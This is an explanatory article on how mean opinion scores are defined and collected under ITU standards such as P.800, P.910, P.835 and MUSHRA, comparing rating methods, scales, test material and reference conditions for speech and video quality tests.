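# Mean Opinion Scores and the ITU-T Procedures for Collecting Human Quality Ratings

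## What a mean opinion score is and where the procedures come from

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating that a group of people give to the quality of a sound, picture or video. Telephone engineers developed it to find out how good a connection seemed to the people using it. Engineers now also use it to evaluate video streaming, noise suppression and codecs (the algorithms that compress speech or video for transmission). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes the standard procedures for collecting these ratings.

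In the commonest kind of test, people hear or see one item at a time and choose one of five labels. ETSI's *Multimedia quality measurement; End-to-end quality measurement framework* (2011), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, gives the labels and their numbers:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 5 |
| Good | 4 |
| Fair | 3 |
| Poor | 2 |
| Bad | 1 |

A person who gives ratings in such a test is a rater (the standards say "subject"). If N raters give the scores r₁, r₂, … r_N, then

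MOS = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Five raters who give 5, 4, 4, 3 and 4 produce a MOS of 4.0. Five others who give 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2 also produce a MOS of 4.0, although they disagree more. The standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings scatter around their mean, is about 0.7 for the first group and 1.4 for the second. To calculate it, one subtracts the mean from each rating, squares the results, adds them up, divides by one less than the number of ratings and takes the square root.

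Besides the scale from 1 to 5, ETSI lists scales with seven or ten categories and a continuous scale from 0 to 100 on which the five words serve only as marks. A MOS of 4 therefore means little to a reader who does not know the scale.

Three more terms recur throughout the standards. A stimulus is the single clip or image that a rater judges. A condition is the system or setting under test, such as a codec at a given bit rate. A test normally includes several stimuli for each condition. The reference is the unimpaired original, such as a recording before compression.

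Engineers calculate a MOS for a single stimulus or for a whole condition, and practice differs between fields. In speech tests, analysts usually average all the ratings of all the recordings that went through one system, according to *Video MOS vs speech MOS*, a page from the US telecommunications agency NTIA. They can pool ratings this way because different talkers and sentences tend to get similar scores, so each recording needs only 6 to 12 ratings. Video analysts look at individual files and typically collect ratings from 15 or 24 people for each. If eight people rate each of twelve recordings of one codec, the codec's MOS rests on 96 ratings, but each recording's MOS rests on only eight and is much less certain.

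### Why telephone engineers needed opinions

Telephone companies wanted to know whether their customers would find a connection satisfactory. Engineers can measure loss or noise on a line with an instrument, but customers experience all the faults at once. CCITT was the ITU committee for telephone standards, and became ITU-T in 1993. Its *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1988) lists some of these faults: loss that varies with frequency, noise on the circuit and in the room, echo, distortion, delay, and sidetone (the sound of one's own voice in the earpiece). The committee wanted a method that would work for any of these faults and their combinations, so it chose to reproduce, as far as possible, everything relevant in a real telephone conversation and then ask the participants what they thought.

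Digital telephony strengthened the case for asking listeners' opinions. The instrument tests of the time sent pure tones and bands of noise through the equipment. These tests suited pulse-code modulation, which transmits the height of the sound wave as a number at each of many instants. They did not properly measure the distortion from a newer technique that halved the bit rate by transmitting differences between successive values. In 1988 CCITT held that no objective method of measuring speech quality had yet been established, and that listening tests with reference conditions were the only suitable way to measure digital speech systems. It added that any future instrument would have to be checked against tests with people.

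Laboratories had difficulty comparing opinions that came from different groups of people, so CCITT standardized a way to degrade speech by a known amount. This was the modulated noise reference unit, which goes back to a 1962 article by Law and Seymour. The unit multiplies random noise by the speech signal, so that the noise gets louder and quieter with the voice, and adds the result to the unaltered speech. The operator sets the ratio of speech power to noise power in decibels, and a lower ratio sounds rougher. A laboratory could include several of these settings in its test alongside a new codec and report which setting people found as good as the codec.

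ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) still gives much the same reason for asking viewers: instruments may not fully characterise how a television system performs, so opinions are needed to supplement signal measurements.

### From conversation tests to P.800

The 1988 text was Recommendation P.80, which had been numbered P.74 in the preceding set of standards. It put conversation tests first and referred readers to British Telecom's detailed procedure. CCITT also described SIBYL, a system that the American telephone company AT&T used at Bell Laboratories. Staff volunteered to let a small share of their ordinary internal calls pass through equipment that altered the transmission quality. After an altered call, the volunteer dialled a digit to rate it, and a computer recorded the rating. SIBYL kept much of the realism of a customer survey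 while letting engineers control the faults on the line.

Listening-only tests had a lower standing than conversation tests. CCITT allowed them for faults that affected people only as listeners, such as some kinds of distortion, but thought them unwise for sidetone. It also wanted enough comparison with full conversation tests before anyone relied on the results.

Five years later, listening tests had moved up to the recommended methods, alongside conversation tests, in ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1993). An annex sets out absolute category rating (ACR), in which raters hear each stimulus on its own and choose a label. In August 1996, ITU revised the document again, added a procedure for comparing two samples, and renumbered the document P.800. That edition, ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), is still in force.

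Listening tests still do not measure how delay affects a conversation. Delay makes people talk over each other, but someone listening to a recorded sentence does not experience this. A codec can therefore receive a high MOS in a listening test and still be part of a connection that is tiresome to talk on.

A typical listening test today has 20 to 100 participants, who complete one to four sessions of 30 to 45 minutes each, according to NTIA's *Listening experiment archive*. They often hear sentences from a standard set that balances the sounds of English.

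The term "mean opinion score" was also used outside the laboratory, with a different scale. Recommendation P.82, which dates from 1976, covered surveys in which interviewers asked telephone users about their last international call. CCITT offered four answers, scored 4 for excellent, 3 for good, 2 for fair and 1 for poor. It stopped at four because people who hear the choices read aloud often cannot keep more than four distinct in memory, whereas people who see them in writing can manage five or more. It reported the MOS together with the percentage of users who had had difficulty in talking or hearing.

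The ITU deleted P.82 on 30 June 2009 because the four-point scale was obsolete, according to *Telephone transmission quality, telephone installations, local line networks*, its list of P-series standards. The five-point scale adds the label "bad" at the bottom, which raises the number for every other label by one. A score of 3.0 from an old four-point survey therefore means "good" rather than "fair".

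### Which document governs what

ITU-T, the standardization sector of ITU, deals with telephone and data networks, and ITU-R, the radiocommunication sector, deals with radio and broadcasting. Both publish their standards as Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Groups of experts from governments, companies and universities write them. Study Group 12 of ITU-T is responsible for the P series.

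These are the Recommendations that matter most for a MOS:

| Recommendation | Subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| P.800 | Telephone speech, by conversation and by listening | August 1996, in force |
| P.800.1 | Names for the different kinds of MOS | July 2016, in force |
| P.800.2 | How to interpret and report a MOS | July 2016, in force |
| P.808 | Speech tests by crowdsourcing, with raters recruited online | On ITU's list of April 2025 |
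| P.835 | Speech systems with noise suppression | Approved 29 July 2026 |
| P.910 | Video, audio and the two together | Approved 29 July 2026, in force |
| BT.500 | Television images | May 2023, in force |

The two companions to P.800 are ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* (2016) and *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (2016). Neither replaces P.800's 1996 test procedures. BT.500 is the only ITU-R document in the table. Its first edition dates from 1974, and ITU approved the current one, the fifteenth revision, on 28 May 2023.

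ITU revised two of the texts, P.835 and P.910, in the summer of 2026. Its *Executive Summary, SG12, June 2026* (2026) lists both revisions among those to which Study Group 12 consented at its meeting in Geneva from 9 to 17 June. After consent, a text goes through a final round of comments before approval, and both were approved on 29 July. The title of P.835, the noise-suppression standard, is now slightly broader and includes terminals such as telephones and headsets. According to ITU's *Subjective test methodology for evaluating speech communication systems* (2026), P.835 raters score the speech, the background noise and the overall quality separately, because a single score leaves them unsure which of these to judge.

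ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026) is the new edition of P.910, so far available only as a prepublished version. It covers one-way viewing and listening, but not video calls or other uses in which people respond to each other. Its scope is wide because it has absorbed P.911, which dealt with sound and picture together, and P.913, which dealt with internet video and television "in any environment", not only in a controlled laboratory.

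The October 2023 edition of P.910 incorporated the contents of P.911 and P.913, so the study group proposed deleting them, according to a circular to ITU members (ITU, 2023). No member objected. The page for P.913, ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of video quality* (2014), confirms the deletion on 2 February 2024 and gives the same reason. Older papers that cite P.911 or P.913 rely on procedures that are now in P.910, though later revision may have changed the details.

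### Scores from people and scores from software

Many scores called MOS are calculated by software, without human raters. Engineers often prefer this method because tests with people are expensive. Such a test needs a dedicated room and, by ETSI's estimate, around thirty observers for a reliable mean. A company that wants to monitor millions of calls has to use software.

Before the current software existed, ITU's *Models for predicting transmission quality from objective measurements* (1993) described programs that calculated a "conversation opinion score" from a line's measured properties. It also compared the calculated values with observed ones.

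ITU prescribes terms that show where a score comes from. A subjective score comes from a test with people, an objective score from a model that analyses a signal, and a third kind from a network planning model, which uses the design of a connection and can give a score before anyone builds it. The terms also distinguish listening, talking and conversational quality, so MOS-LQS is a listening-quality score from people and MOS-LQO is one from an objective model. "Objective" means only that an instrument or a program produced the score, and does not imply that the score is more accurate.

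Models that predict quality depend on human ratings, because developers judge a model by how well its output agrees with ratings that people gave to the same material. Some models compare the processed signal with the full reference, and some compare it with a few features of the reference. Others, called no-reference models, have only the processed signal, which makes their task the hardest. In 2011 ETSI reported that no video model of this last kind was yet a standard. It also warned that when a video model combines several measures of visible faults, one unreliable measure can make the predicted MOS wrong. ITU records that by June 2026 the study group had consented to a set of no-reference models for full high-definition video.

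A program that makes no random choices gives the same file the same score every time, but the model may still misjudge a kind of distortion that was absent from the material its developers used. Models also go out of date. ITU replaced its speech model P.861, which had known limitations, with P.862, known as PESQ. It withdrew PESQ on 5 January 2024 and now refers users to P.863. PESQ's raw output was not on the MOS scale, so engineers needed a separate formula, P.862.1, to convert it to a MOS-LQO. A calculated MOS is therefore hard to interpret without the name and version of the model that produced it.

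## Choosing the question and the rating scale

A score from human raters is also hard to interpret without knowing what the raters heard or saw, what question they answered and which answers they could choose from. A codec that alters a speaker's voice but keeps it clear may score well if listeners judge each recording on its own, but badly if they compare it with the original.

### Rating one stimulus at a time

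In absolute category rating (ACR), where raters judge each stimulus on its own, the five labels from "excellent" to "bad" normally describe quality. P.800 allows two other questions about speech, each with its own labels, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation* (2011), a review by NTIA's research laboratory:

| Score | Listening effort | Loudness preference |
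|---|---|---|
| 5 | Complete relaxation possible; no effort required | Much louder than preferred |
| 4 | Attention necessary; no appreciable effort required | Louder than preferred |
| 3 | Moderate effort required | Preferred |
| 2 | Considerable effort required | Quieter than preferred |
| 1 | No meaning understood with any feasible effort | Much quieter than preferred |

The best answer on the loudness scale is 3, so a MOS of 5 would mean that everyone found the speech much too loud. A mean of 3.0 is ambiguous, because everyone may have been content, or half the raters may have found the speech much too loud and the other half much too quiet.

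ACR resembles ordinary use because people on the telephone or watching a film rarely have the original to compare with. Without the original, however, raters can overlook changes. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences notes that viewers may accept a shift in a video's colours because they expect colours to vary with the lighting. Similarly, speech systems built on generative neural networks can produce clear, human-sounding speech with a wrong speech sound or a different voice. Lechler and Balić (2025) warn in *MUSHRA-1S* that listeners don't detect such errors unless they have a reference.

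ACR can also be too imprecise for decisions that depend on small differences. A sports broadcaster, for instance, may want to know the bit rate at which a high-resolution stream starts to look better than a low-resolution one. *Video Quality Assessment for Resolution Cross-Over in Live Sports* (2025) assumed plausible true quality values and simulated ratings from 33 people, with as much scatter as in a real data set. The cross-over points calculated from these ratings could be far from the true ones.

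ACR with hidden reference (ACR-HR) is a partial remedy. The experimenter includes the original in the test without telling raters which stimulus it is. For each rater, the analyst then calculates a difference score:

difference score = rating of the processed version − rating of the reference + 5

A rater who gives the reference 4 and the processed version 3 produces a difference score of 4. Two equal ratings produce a 5. The mean of the difference scores is the differential mean opinion score, or DMOS. According to the survey *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment* (2025), subtracting the reference rating reduces the influence of the video's content on the result.

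When the original is mediocre, the formula cannot produce a low difference score. If a rater gives the reference 3, even the lowest rating for the processed version, 1, produces a difference score of 3. A processed version rated higher than its reference scores above the top of the five-point scale. For example, a 4 against a reference rated 3 gives a score of 6.

### Comparing two versions

In degradation category rating (DCR), the rater hears or sees the reference, knowing that it is the reference, and then the processed version. The rater says how noticeable or annoying the damage is. Video engineers also call this method the double stimulus impairment scale (DSIS). The labels for speech and video differ slightly:

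| Score | Speech (P.800) | Video (P.910) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Degradation is inaudible | Imperceptible |
| 4 | Degradation is audible but not annoying | Perceptible but not annoying |
| 3 | Degradation is slightly annoying | Slightly annoying |
| 2 | Degradation is annoying | Annoying |
| 1 | Degradation is very annoying | Very annoying |

The analyst averages the ratings as in ACR. The video-compression group MPEG used the DCR procedure but replaced these labels with "excellent" to "bad", so a 4 in its tests meant "good".

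DCR suits questions about how faithfully a system reproduces the original. *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score (MOS) and Just Noticeable Difference (JND)?* (2026) gives this as the reason for choosing it over ACR. Viewers in the earlier test that measured just noticeable differences, the smallest changes people can detect, had also compared each video with a reference. According to *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment*, a reference can make raters more sensitive to distortion. People ordinarily watch without one, so a company that relies on DCR may spend money removing faults that its customers would not have noticed.

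Unlike DCR, comparison category rating (CCR) lets raters say that a processed version is better than the original. Raters hear or see the original and the processed version in random order and rate the second against the first: much better (3), better (2), slightly better (1), about the same (0), slightly worse (−1), worse (−2) or much worse (−3). When the processed version comes first, the analyst reverses the sign, so if a rater calls the original "better", the processed version scores −2. The mean of these scores is a comparison MOS, which is positive when raters on average preferred the processed version.

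Pair comparison is simpler still, because raters only choose the better of two versions. The analyst counts the choices and tests whether chance could explain the split. If 20 people compare the same two versions, at least 15 must choose the same one for a two-sided test to be significant at the usual 5% level. The count shows how many people prefer a version, but not how large the difference seemed to them.

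The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of systems. Comparing n systems with each other takes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five systems and 190 for twenty. Pairwise votes are still popular for ranking chatbots, where no reference exists.

*A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation* (Pinson and Janowski, 2014) gives "pair comparison" as another name for CCR, which uses a seven-point scale, but the 2023 edition of ITU's P.910 lists the two as separate methods.

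### Speed and sensitivity

A study by the Japanese telephone company NTT shows how much time a comparison takes. The same 48 people rated 42 videos with several methods. Two of these have not come up so far. In SAMVIQ, the viewer sees several versions of one video, can replay them and adjusts their ratings relative to each other. In DSCQS, the viewer sees the original and the processed version twice, without knowing which is which, and rates both on a continuous scale. Pinson (2020), in *Confidence Intervals for Subjective Tests and Objective Metrics*, used NTT's figures to compare the methods' confidence intervals, the ranges of uncertainty around each MOS:

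| Method | Seconds per rating | Ease of use (5 = easy) | Width of confidence interval (five-point ACR = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR, five points | 12 | 4.33 | 100% |
| ACR, eleven points | 14 | 3.25 | 110% |
| DCR | 20 | 3.92 | 95% |
| SAMVIQ | 29 | 3.48 | 95% |
| DSCQS | 41 | 3.31 | 115% |

The widths account for how much of each scale the raters used. For ACR-HR with five points, the figure was 120%, because subtracting one rating from another combines the scatter of both.

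Raters can give five ACR ratings in the time they need for three DCR ratings. A confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so five ratings instead of three make it about 23% narrower. Using DCR instead of ACR made it only 5% narrower, a difference that Pinson considers too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between tests. For videos that range from very good to very bad, as NTT's did, recruiting more raters for an ACR test is therefore a better use of the money than showing a reference. The videos also ranked in much the same order under every method, with correlations of at least 0.97 between each pair of methods.

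Two methods can correlate highly and still lead to different decisions about two similar videos. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing*, tested this with 15 clips of people talking to a camera. Ten of the originals were good (average MOS 4.65) and five were only fair (average 3.4). The researchers degraded the clips in 87 ways, including blur, compression and freezing, and collected ratings online with both ACR-HR and CCR. The two methods' scores for these conditions correlated at about 0.97 for the good originals and 0.96 for the fair ones.

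ACR-HR took about half the time and money, but raters used little of its scale when the original was only fair. If the original averages 3.4, for example, the lowest possible difference score is 1 − 3.4 + 5 = 2.6. CCR also recorded improvements over the original when software had sharpened an enlarged video.

The same researchers then looked for the bit rate above which viewers no longer see an improvement. Video services use this figure to decide how much data to send. For good originals at 1080p, it was 8.0 megabits per second according to ACR-HR and 4.9 according to CCR. At 720p, ACR-HR gave the lower figure, 2.7 compared with 4.6 for CCR.

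To see which method was right, Naderi and Cutler asked raters to choose directly between the two versions in five important pairs. With good originals, CCR agreed with the direct choice in all five pairs, and ACR-HR in two. With fair originals, CCR agreed in three pairs and ACR-HR in one. Five pairs are too few for a reliable rate of agreement, and pair comparison is more similar to CCR, where raters also make explicit comparisons, than to ACR-HR. Naderi and Cutler recommend CCR for blur, scaling, restoration and originals that are less than good, and ACR-HR for finding general trends cheaply when the originals are good.

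### Rating several versions side by side

Audio engineers often use MUSHRA, which stands for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". An anchor is a stimulus of known quality that the experimenter adds to steady the raters' use of the scale. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes the procedure. The listener has a slider for each version of a recording and can switch freely between the versions and a labeled reference. The sliders run from 0 to 100 in five equal bands, from "bad" (0 to 20) to "excellent" (80 to 100).

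The versions include the reference again, this time unmarked, and at least two anchors. The anchors are copies of the original without the frequencies above 3.5 kHz or 7 kHz, so they sound muffled. A test of eight systems therefore has eleven sliders. ITU recommends no more than twelve sliders, excerpts of about ten seconds, and experienced, trained listeners. Analysts summarise the ratings with a median or a mean.

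Listeners typically form a rough impression, put the versions in order and only then set exact grades. Comparing the versions with each other helps when two systems both sound much worse than the original but differ only slightly, because a listener who compared each system only with the original might miss the difference. The European Broadcasting Union had earlier tried the ITU's telephone methods on broadcast sound, but none of them combined an absolute scale, comparison with a reference and small confidence intervals from a reasonable number of listeners.

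MUSHRA is meant for sound of intermediate quality. Scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80, and if most conditions score above 80, the results may be invalid. ITU has a different method, BS.1116, for barely audible faults, in which the listener's main task is to detect the fault. ITU also objects that people often apply the name MUSHRA to tests without a reference and anchors.

The limit of twelve versions makes MUSHRA awkward for comparing dozens of codecs or following one product over several years. Lechler and Balić of Cisco designed MUSHRA-1S for these cases. Listeners rate one system at a time on the MUSHRA scale, always next to the same anchor and reference. The researchers compared it with standard MUSHRA and ACR on 100 clean speech recordings, using online raters whose first language was English. They collected at least six ratings per recording for the two MUSHRA methods and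 eight for ACR. In a pilot with about 30 ratings per recording, the overall means had settled after roughly six.

The first test compared three versions of the codec Opus that differed clearly in quality, with Opus at a lower bit rate as the anchor. ACR and the two MUSHRA methods ranked the versions in the same order, and scores from the two MUSHRA methods never differed by more than 3.4 points out of 100. In the next test, which used four similar codecs from Cisco and a better anchor, the largest gap between the MUSHRA methods was 0.5 points. Both MUSHRA methods detected a difference between codecs C and D that ACR did not detect.

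The last experiments covered four high-quality codecs: Stablecodec, Bigcodec, ESC and DAC. Stablecodec scored below ESC in MUSHRA-1S with the poorer anchor and in ACR, but not in standard MUSHRA. The disagreement remained after Lechler and Balić collected more ratings and repeated the MUSHRA-1S tests of both codecs. It disappeared with the better anchor, and MUSHRA-1S scores no longer differed significantly from MUSHRA scores. ACR scores did not distinguish neighbouring codecs in this test. Lechler and Balić suspect that the poorer anchor's particular faults affected the ratings, but this does not explain why ACR, which shows no anchor next to each recording, gave the same order.

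These results are good evidence that ACR is too coarse for today's best codecs, but weaker evidence that MUSHRA-1S scores are accurate, because the researchers treated standard MUSHRA scores as correct. MUSHRA-1S has the same scale, reference and anchor as MUSHRA, so one would expect it to agree with MUSHRA better than ACR does. The researchers also rescaled its scores to match MUSHRA's values for the anchor and the reference. The ITU advises against using additional anchors to rescale results between tests, and it does not intend MUSHRA for the top of the quality range.

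### Three questions about noisy speech

Noise suppression can damage the voice while removing the hum of a fan. Listeners asked for a single score would weigh these two effects differently, which would add scatter to the ratings. P.835 therefore has them rate the speech and the noise separately. On scales from 1 to 5, listeners rate the speech from "very distorted" to "not distorted", the background noise from "very intrusive" to "not noticeable", and the overall quality from "bad" to "excellent". The revised P.835, ITU's *Subjective test methodology for evaluating speech communication systems and terminals* (2026), also covers speech in noise more generally.

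ITU's MUSHRA standard allows only one question per trial, because several at once can confuse or overburden listeners. P.835 asks several, but deals with this risk by directing the listener's attention to one aspect at a time. In the online version that Naderi and Cutler describe in *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (2020), listeners hear the clip again before each rating. The order of the speech and noise questions varies, but the overall question always comes last. Playing the clip only once would save a lot of time, but they found that it changed the results significantly. Their three-question test cost about twice as much as an ACR test.

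The extra answers show why an overall score is high or low. Naderi and Cutler used the method in a competition between noise suppressors, with about 2,600 ratings per entry. These are three of the entries, together with the unprocessed recordings:

| System | Speech | Background noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 3.89 | 2.61 | 2.77 |
| Team 18 | 3.50 | 4.52 | 3.42 |
| Team 16 | 3.79 | 3.76 | 3.37 |
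| Team 28 | 2.86 | 3.60 | 2.64 |

Teams 18 and 16 have almost the same overall score, but Team 18 removed more noise and did more harm to the voice. Team 28 reduced the noise by a full point and still made the recordings worse overall. From the results of the whole competition and a set of reference conditions, the researchers derived a formula:

overall = −0.844 + 0.644 × speech + 0.452 × background noise

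An extra point for speech thus raises the predicted overall score about 1.4 times as much as an extra point for background noise. An older formula from a different data set gives a similar ratio, 1.56. Both formulas describe averages over many systems and don't show how any one listener weighs speech against background noise.

The competition results also include a "DMOS", but the researchers calculated it by subtracting the score of the unprocessed recordings without then adding five, as ACR-HR does. A DMOS of 0 therefore means "no change" in these results, whereas in ACR-HR a DMOS of 5 means "as good as the reference".

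### What the wording changes

Text-to-speech researchers rely heavily on MOS but often don't report what they asked listeners. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from two speech research venues, Interspeech and the Speech Synthesis Workshop, in 2021 and 2022. Most papers did not report the scale's labels, the instructions to listeners or the increment between permitted answers (a half point or a whole point, for instance). Among those that did, these details varied. It was often unclear whether listeners had rated the speech's naturalness or its overall quality.

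The two questions produce different scores. Across the surveyed papers, recordings of real human speech received a higher MOS on average when listeners rated quality than when they rated naturalness. The papers used different recordings and listeners, so this comparison alone cannot prove that the question caused the difference. Kirkland and colleagues therefore ran several listening tests with the same stimuli and varied only the instructions or the scale's increment. Changing either one changed the MOS of some systems.

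The wording affected only some systems' scores, so adding a fixed amount to every score can't correct for it. Two papers may also rank the same systems differently simply because raters were asked about naturalness in one and quality in the other.

### How many points, and how far apart

Five points can seem too few to capture small differences, and some experimenters use nine or eleven points, or a continuous scale. ITU (2021) listed this change as "discouraged but acceptable" in P.913. When ITU merged P.913 into P.910 in 2023, it moved the change to a list of "controversial" ones.

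Direct comparisons do not favour longer scales. According to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, one experiment had people rate the same videos on five-, nine- and eleven-point scales and a continuous scale, and found no significant difference between the results. In NTT's study, raters found the eleven-point scale the hardest method to use. It was also slower and slightly less precise than the five-point scale. Pinson and Janowski conclude that continuous scales have more levels than people can tell apart.

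Psychologists have found something similar for questionnaires that ask how much people agree with a statement. Simms, quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), recommends six options and doubts that more would help much. He prefers an even number because it removes the middle option, which people without a clear opinion tend to choose. Quality scales keep their middle label, "fair", which describes a level of quality rather than a lack of opinion.

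A coarse scale works as well as it does because the ratings are averaged. If the quality of a clip lies between "fair" and "good", some raters will choose 3 and others 4, and if 40% choose 4, the MOS is 3.4. The mean can show differences that no single rating could. Averaging does not help at the ends of the scale. If nearly everyone gives two excellent codecs a 5, their means will barely differ however many people take part. Lechler and Balić found this kind of saturation in ACR. Their MUSHRA methods had a finer scale, but also a reference and an anchor, so the experiments do not show whether the extra points made any difference.

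Very short scales lose information. In two studies of public safety video, viewers rated clips on the five-point scale and also said whether each was acceptable. Pinson calculated how far apart two means had to be for about 95% of pairs to differ significantly. The required difference was 0.6 on the five-point scale, or 15% of the range from 1 to 5, compared with 40% of the range from 0 to 1 for the yes-or-no question. Pinson cautions against comparing such figures across methods in general, but considers this gap large enough to call the yes-or-no question flawed.

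A mean also treats the step from "poor" to "fair" as equal to the step from "good" to "excellent", but the labels are probably not evenly spaced. "Bad" and "excellent" each cover a wider range of quality than the labels between them, according to earlier research that Lechler and Balić cite. Statisticians disagree about whether it is valid to average such ratings at all. Translation could add to the problem, since the nearest word for "fair" in another language may sound more or less favourable.

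In practice, the words on a rating scale seem to matter less than one would expect. Pinson and Janowski cite a review by Zielinski and colleagues that found negligible differences between scales with and without labels. Zielinski suggested that raters ignore the words and treat the points as evenly spaced, or look only at the two ends. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences also describes an experiment in which six laboratories in the United States, France, Germany and Poland used the same audiovisual clips. When at least 24 people took part, the correlation between any two laboratories' ratings was 0.97 or more. But correlation would not show a constant shift, and would be perfect even if every French rating were half a point lower than the American one.

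A study of speech in Chinese, Japanese and English found lower correlations, between 0.90 and 0.95. Each language had its own recordings, so the difference may have come from the recordings rather than the labels. The evidence supports translating the labels for a test that ranks systems within one country. It is too weak to show that a MOS of 3.8 represents the same quality in Japanese and English.

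### Matching the method to the question

| What the test should find out | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How good many systems seem, across a wide range of quality | ACR | Raters miss changes that only a comparison reveals |
| How much quality systems lose, at low cost and with good originals | ACR-HR | Little room on the scale if the original is mediocre |
| How faithfully a system reproduces the original | DCR | No credit for improvements |
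| Whether processing makes the original better or worse | CCR | About twice the time and cost of ACR-HR |
| Which of two similar versions people prefer | Pair comparison | The number of pairs grows quickly |
| How a few audio systems of intermediate quality differ | MUSHRA | At most twelve versions, and trained listeners |
| How many high-quality speech codecs compare over time | MUSHRA-1S | The choice of anchor can change the ranking |
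| Whether noise suppression harms the voice | P.835 | About twice the cost of ACR |

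## Preparing the material and the laboratory session

After choosing a method, engineers select the recordings or video clips to play to the raters, and this selection can change the result. A codec may reproduce a deep voice well and a high one badly, and a bit rate that is ample for footage of a newsreader may be too low for a football crowd.

### Speech recordings

Some of the most detailed public test plans come from 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks. 3GPP's *IVAS Permanent Document IVAS-8b* (2025) is its test plan for IVAS, a codec for calls with spatial sound, in which voices seem to come from different directions. For speech experiments, 3GPP requires three male and three female talkers, so that a codec's score doesn't depend on a single voice. Each talker reads 14 sentences about as long as the Harvard sentences, an English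 set from the 1960s that includes "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks."

The recordings have to be very clean, or listeners will blame a codec for hiss that was already in the recording. Following P.800, 3GPP calls for the voice to be at least 40 decibels above the background noise, or 10,000 times its power, and preferably 50 decibels. Echo in the recording room must fade by 60 decibels within half a second, and preferably within a fifth of a second.

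For tests of noisy speech, 3GPP records the noise separately and mixes it with the clean voices. This lets the experimenter use the same sentences with and without noise. Car noise comes from an ordinary car driven at a steady 80 to 110 kilometres per hour, with the windows closed and the radio off. Street noise may include footsteps and crying babies but not speech, which would distract the listener from the talker.

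Laboratories can also use existing recordings. ITU's Recommendation P.501 includes sentences and speech files prepared for P.800 tests, and ITU's *New Annex D* added six-second files that each combine a female and a male talker. Ready-made files save work and make tests more alike. But codec developers can also obtain them, and a codec tuned on them may score better than it would with unfamiliar speech.

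### Video scenes

Video is harder to compress when the picture contains fine detail or changes quickly. P.910 therefore defines two measures that help experimenters choose a varied set of scenes. Both use the brightness of the pixels:

spatial information of frame n = standard deviation of Sobel(Fₙ)

temporal information of frame n = standard deviation of (Fₙ − Fₙ₋₁)

Fₙ is the brightness of all pixels in frame n. The Sobel filter calculates how steeply the brightness changes around each pixel, so its values are high along edges and low on a plain wall. To measure temporal information, the analyst subtracts the previous frame from frame n, pixel by pixel.

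Suppose a picture has four pixels, all with a brightness of 100. If two of them rise to 140 in the next frame, the differences are 0, 0, 40 and 40, and their standard deviation, the temporal information, is 20. If all four rise to 140, every difference is 40 and the temporal information is zero. A uniform change in lighting therefore has no effect on the measure, while a cut to another scene produces a very high value even if nothing in either scene has moved.

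The traditional summary for a whole clip is its highest frame value, which a single cut can determine. The same motion tends to give a lower temporal value at a higher frame rate, because an object that crosses the screen in one second moves half as far between frames at 60 frames per second as at 30.

Experimenters plot the candidate clips by the two measures and pick some from each region of the plot. The measures do not capture whether a scene is dull or badly filmed, which may also influence the ratings. ITU therefore gives separate guidance on subject matter, production quality and the use of conveniently available footage.

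### Reference conditions

If a new codec receives a MOS of 3.0 in one laboratory and 3.4 in another, it may work better with the second laboratory's language, or the second group of raters may be more generous. If both laboratories included the same reference conditions, and these also scored 0.4 higher in the second, more generous raters are the more likely explanation.

In speech tests, the usual references are the original recording and several settings of the modulated noise reference unit (MNRU), which adds noise that rises and falls with the voice. For each instant of the recording, the unit calculates

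y = x × (1 + 10^(−Q/20) × n)

where x is the speech signal, n is random noise with an average power of 1, and Q is the ratio of speech power to noise power in decibels. Four settings give these amounts of noise:

| Q (dB) | Noise amplitude as a share of the speech | Noise power as a share of the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 32% |
| 15 | 18% | 3.2% |
| 25 | 5.6% | 0.32% |
| 35 | 1.8% | 0.03% |

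Experimenters can now do this in software. MathWorks' *mnru* function follows the 2023 edition of P.810, the MNRU standard, and uses a Q of 15 decibels by default.

The settings provide reference points for interpreting a codec's score. If listeners give speech at 15 decibels a MOS of 2.4 and speech at 25 decibels a MOS of 3.6, a codec with a MOS of 3.0 is halfway between them, so its equivalent Q is about 20 decibels. More generous raters would raise all three scores but leave the equivalent Q much the same. The settings also help catch mistakes. If speech at 15 decibels scores higher than speech at 25, someone has probably mislabelled a file or misunderstood the scale.

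But this reference scale works poorly when the codec's faults sound nothing like noise. The original unit used flat noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. For speech that covers the full range of hearing, ITU (2023) shaped the noise like the average spectrum of speech to make the degradation more representative. Even with shaped noise, no setting sounds like a codec that turns one speech sound into another.

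For IVAS, 3GPP also uses a reference unit that distorts the spatial impression, because added noise doesn't resemble a voice that comes from the wrong direction. The general test layout has 36 conditions: the original, four settings of the MNRU, four of the spatial unit and 27 versions of the codec. The nine reference conditions receive a quarter of all the ratings.

Television tests use clips of very good and very bad quality for a similar purpose. According to the video software company Fora Soft, BT.500 lets experimenters either tell viewers that these clips are extremes or scatter them through the session without comment.

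### Who hears what

In the simplest design, every rater judges every stimulus. A generous rater then raises the scores of all conditions equally, without affecting the differences between them. If each condition had its own group of raters, a generous group could make a mediocre codec look good.

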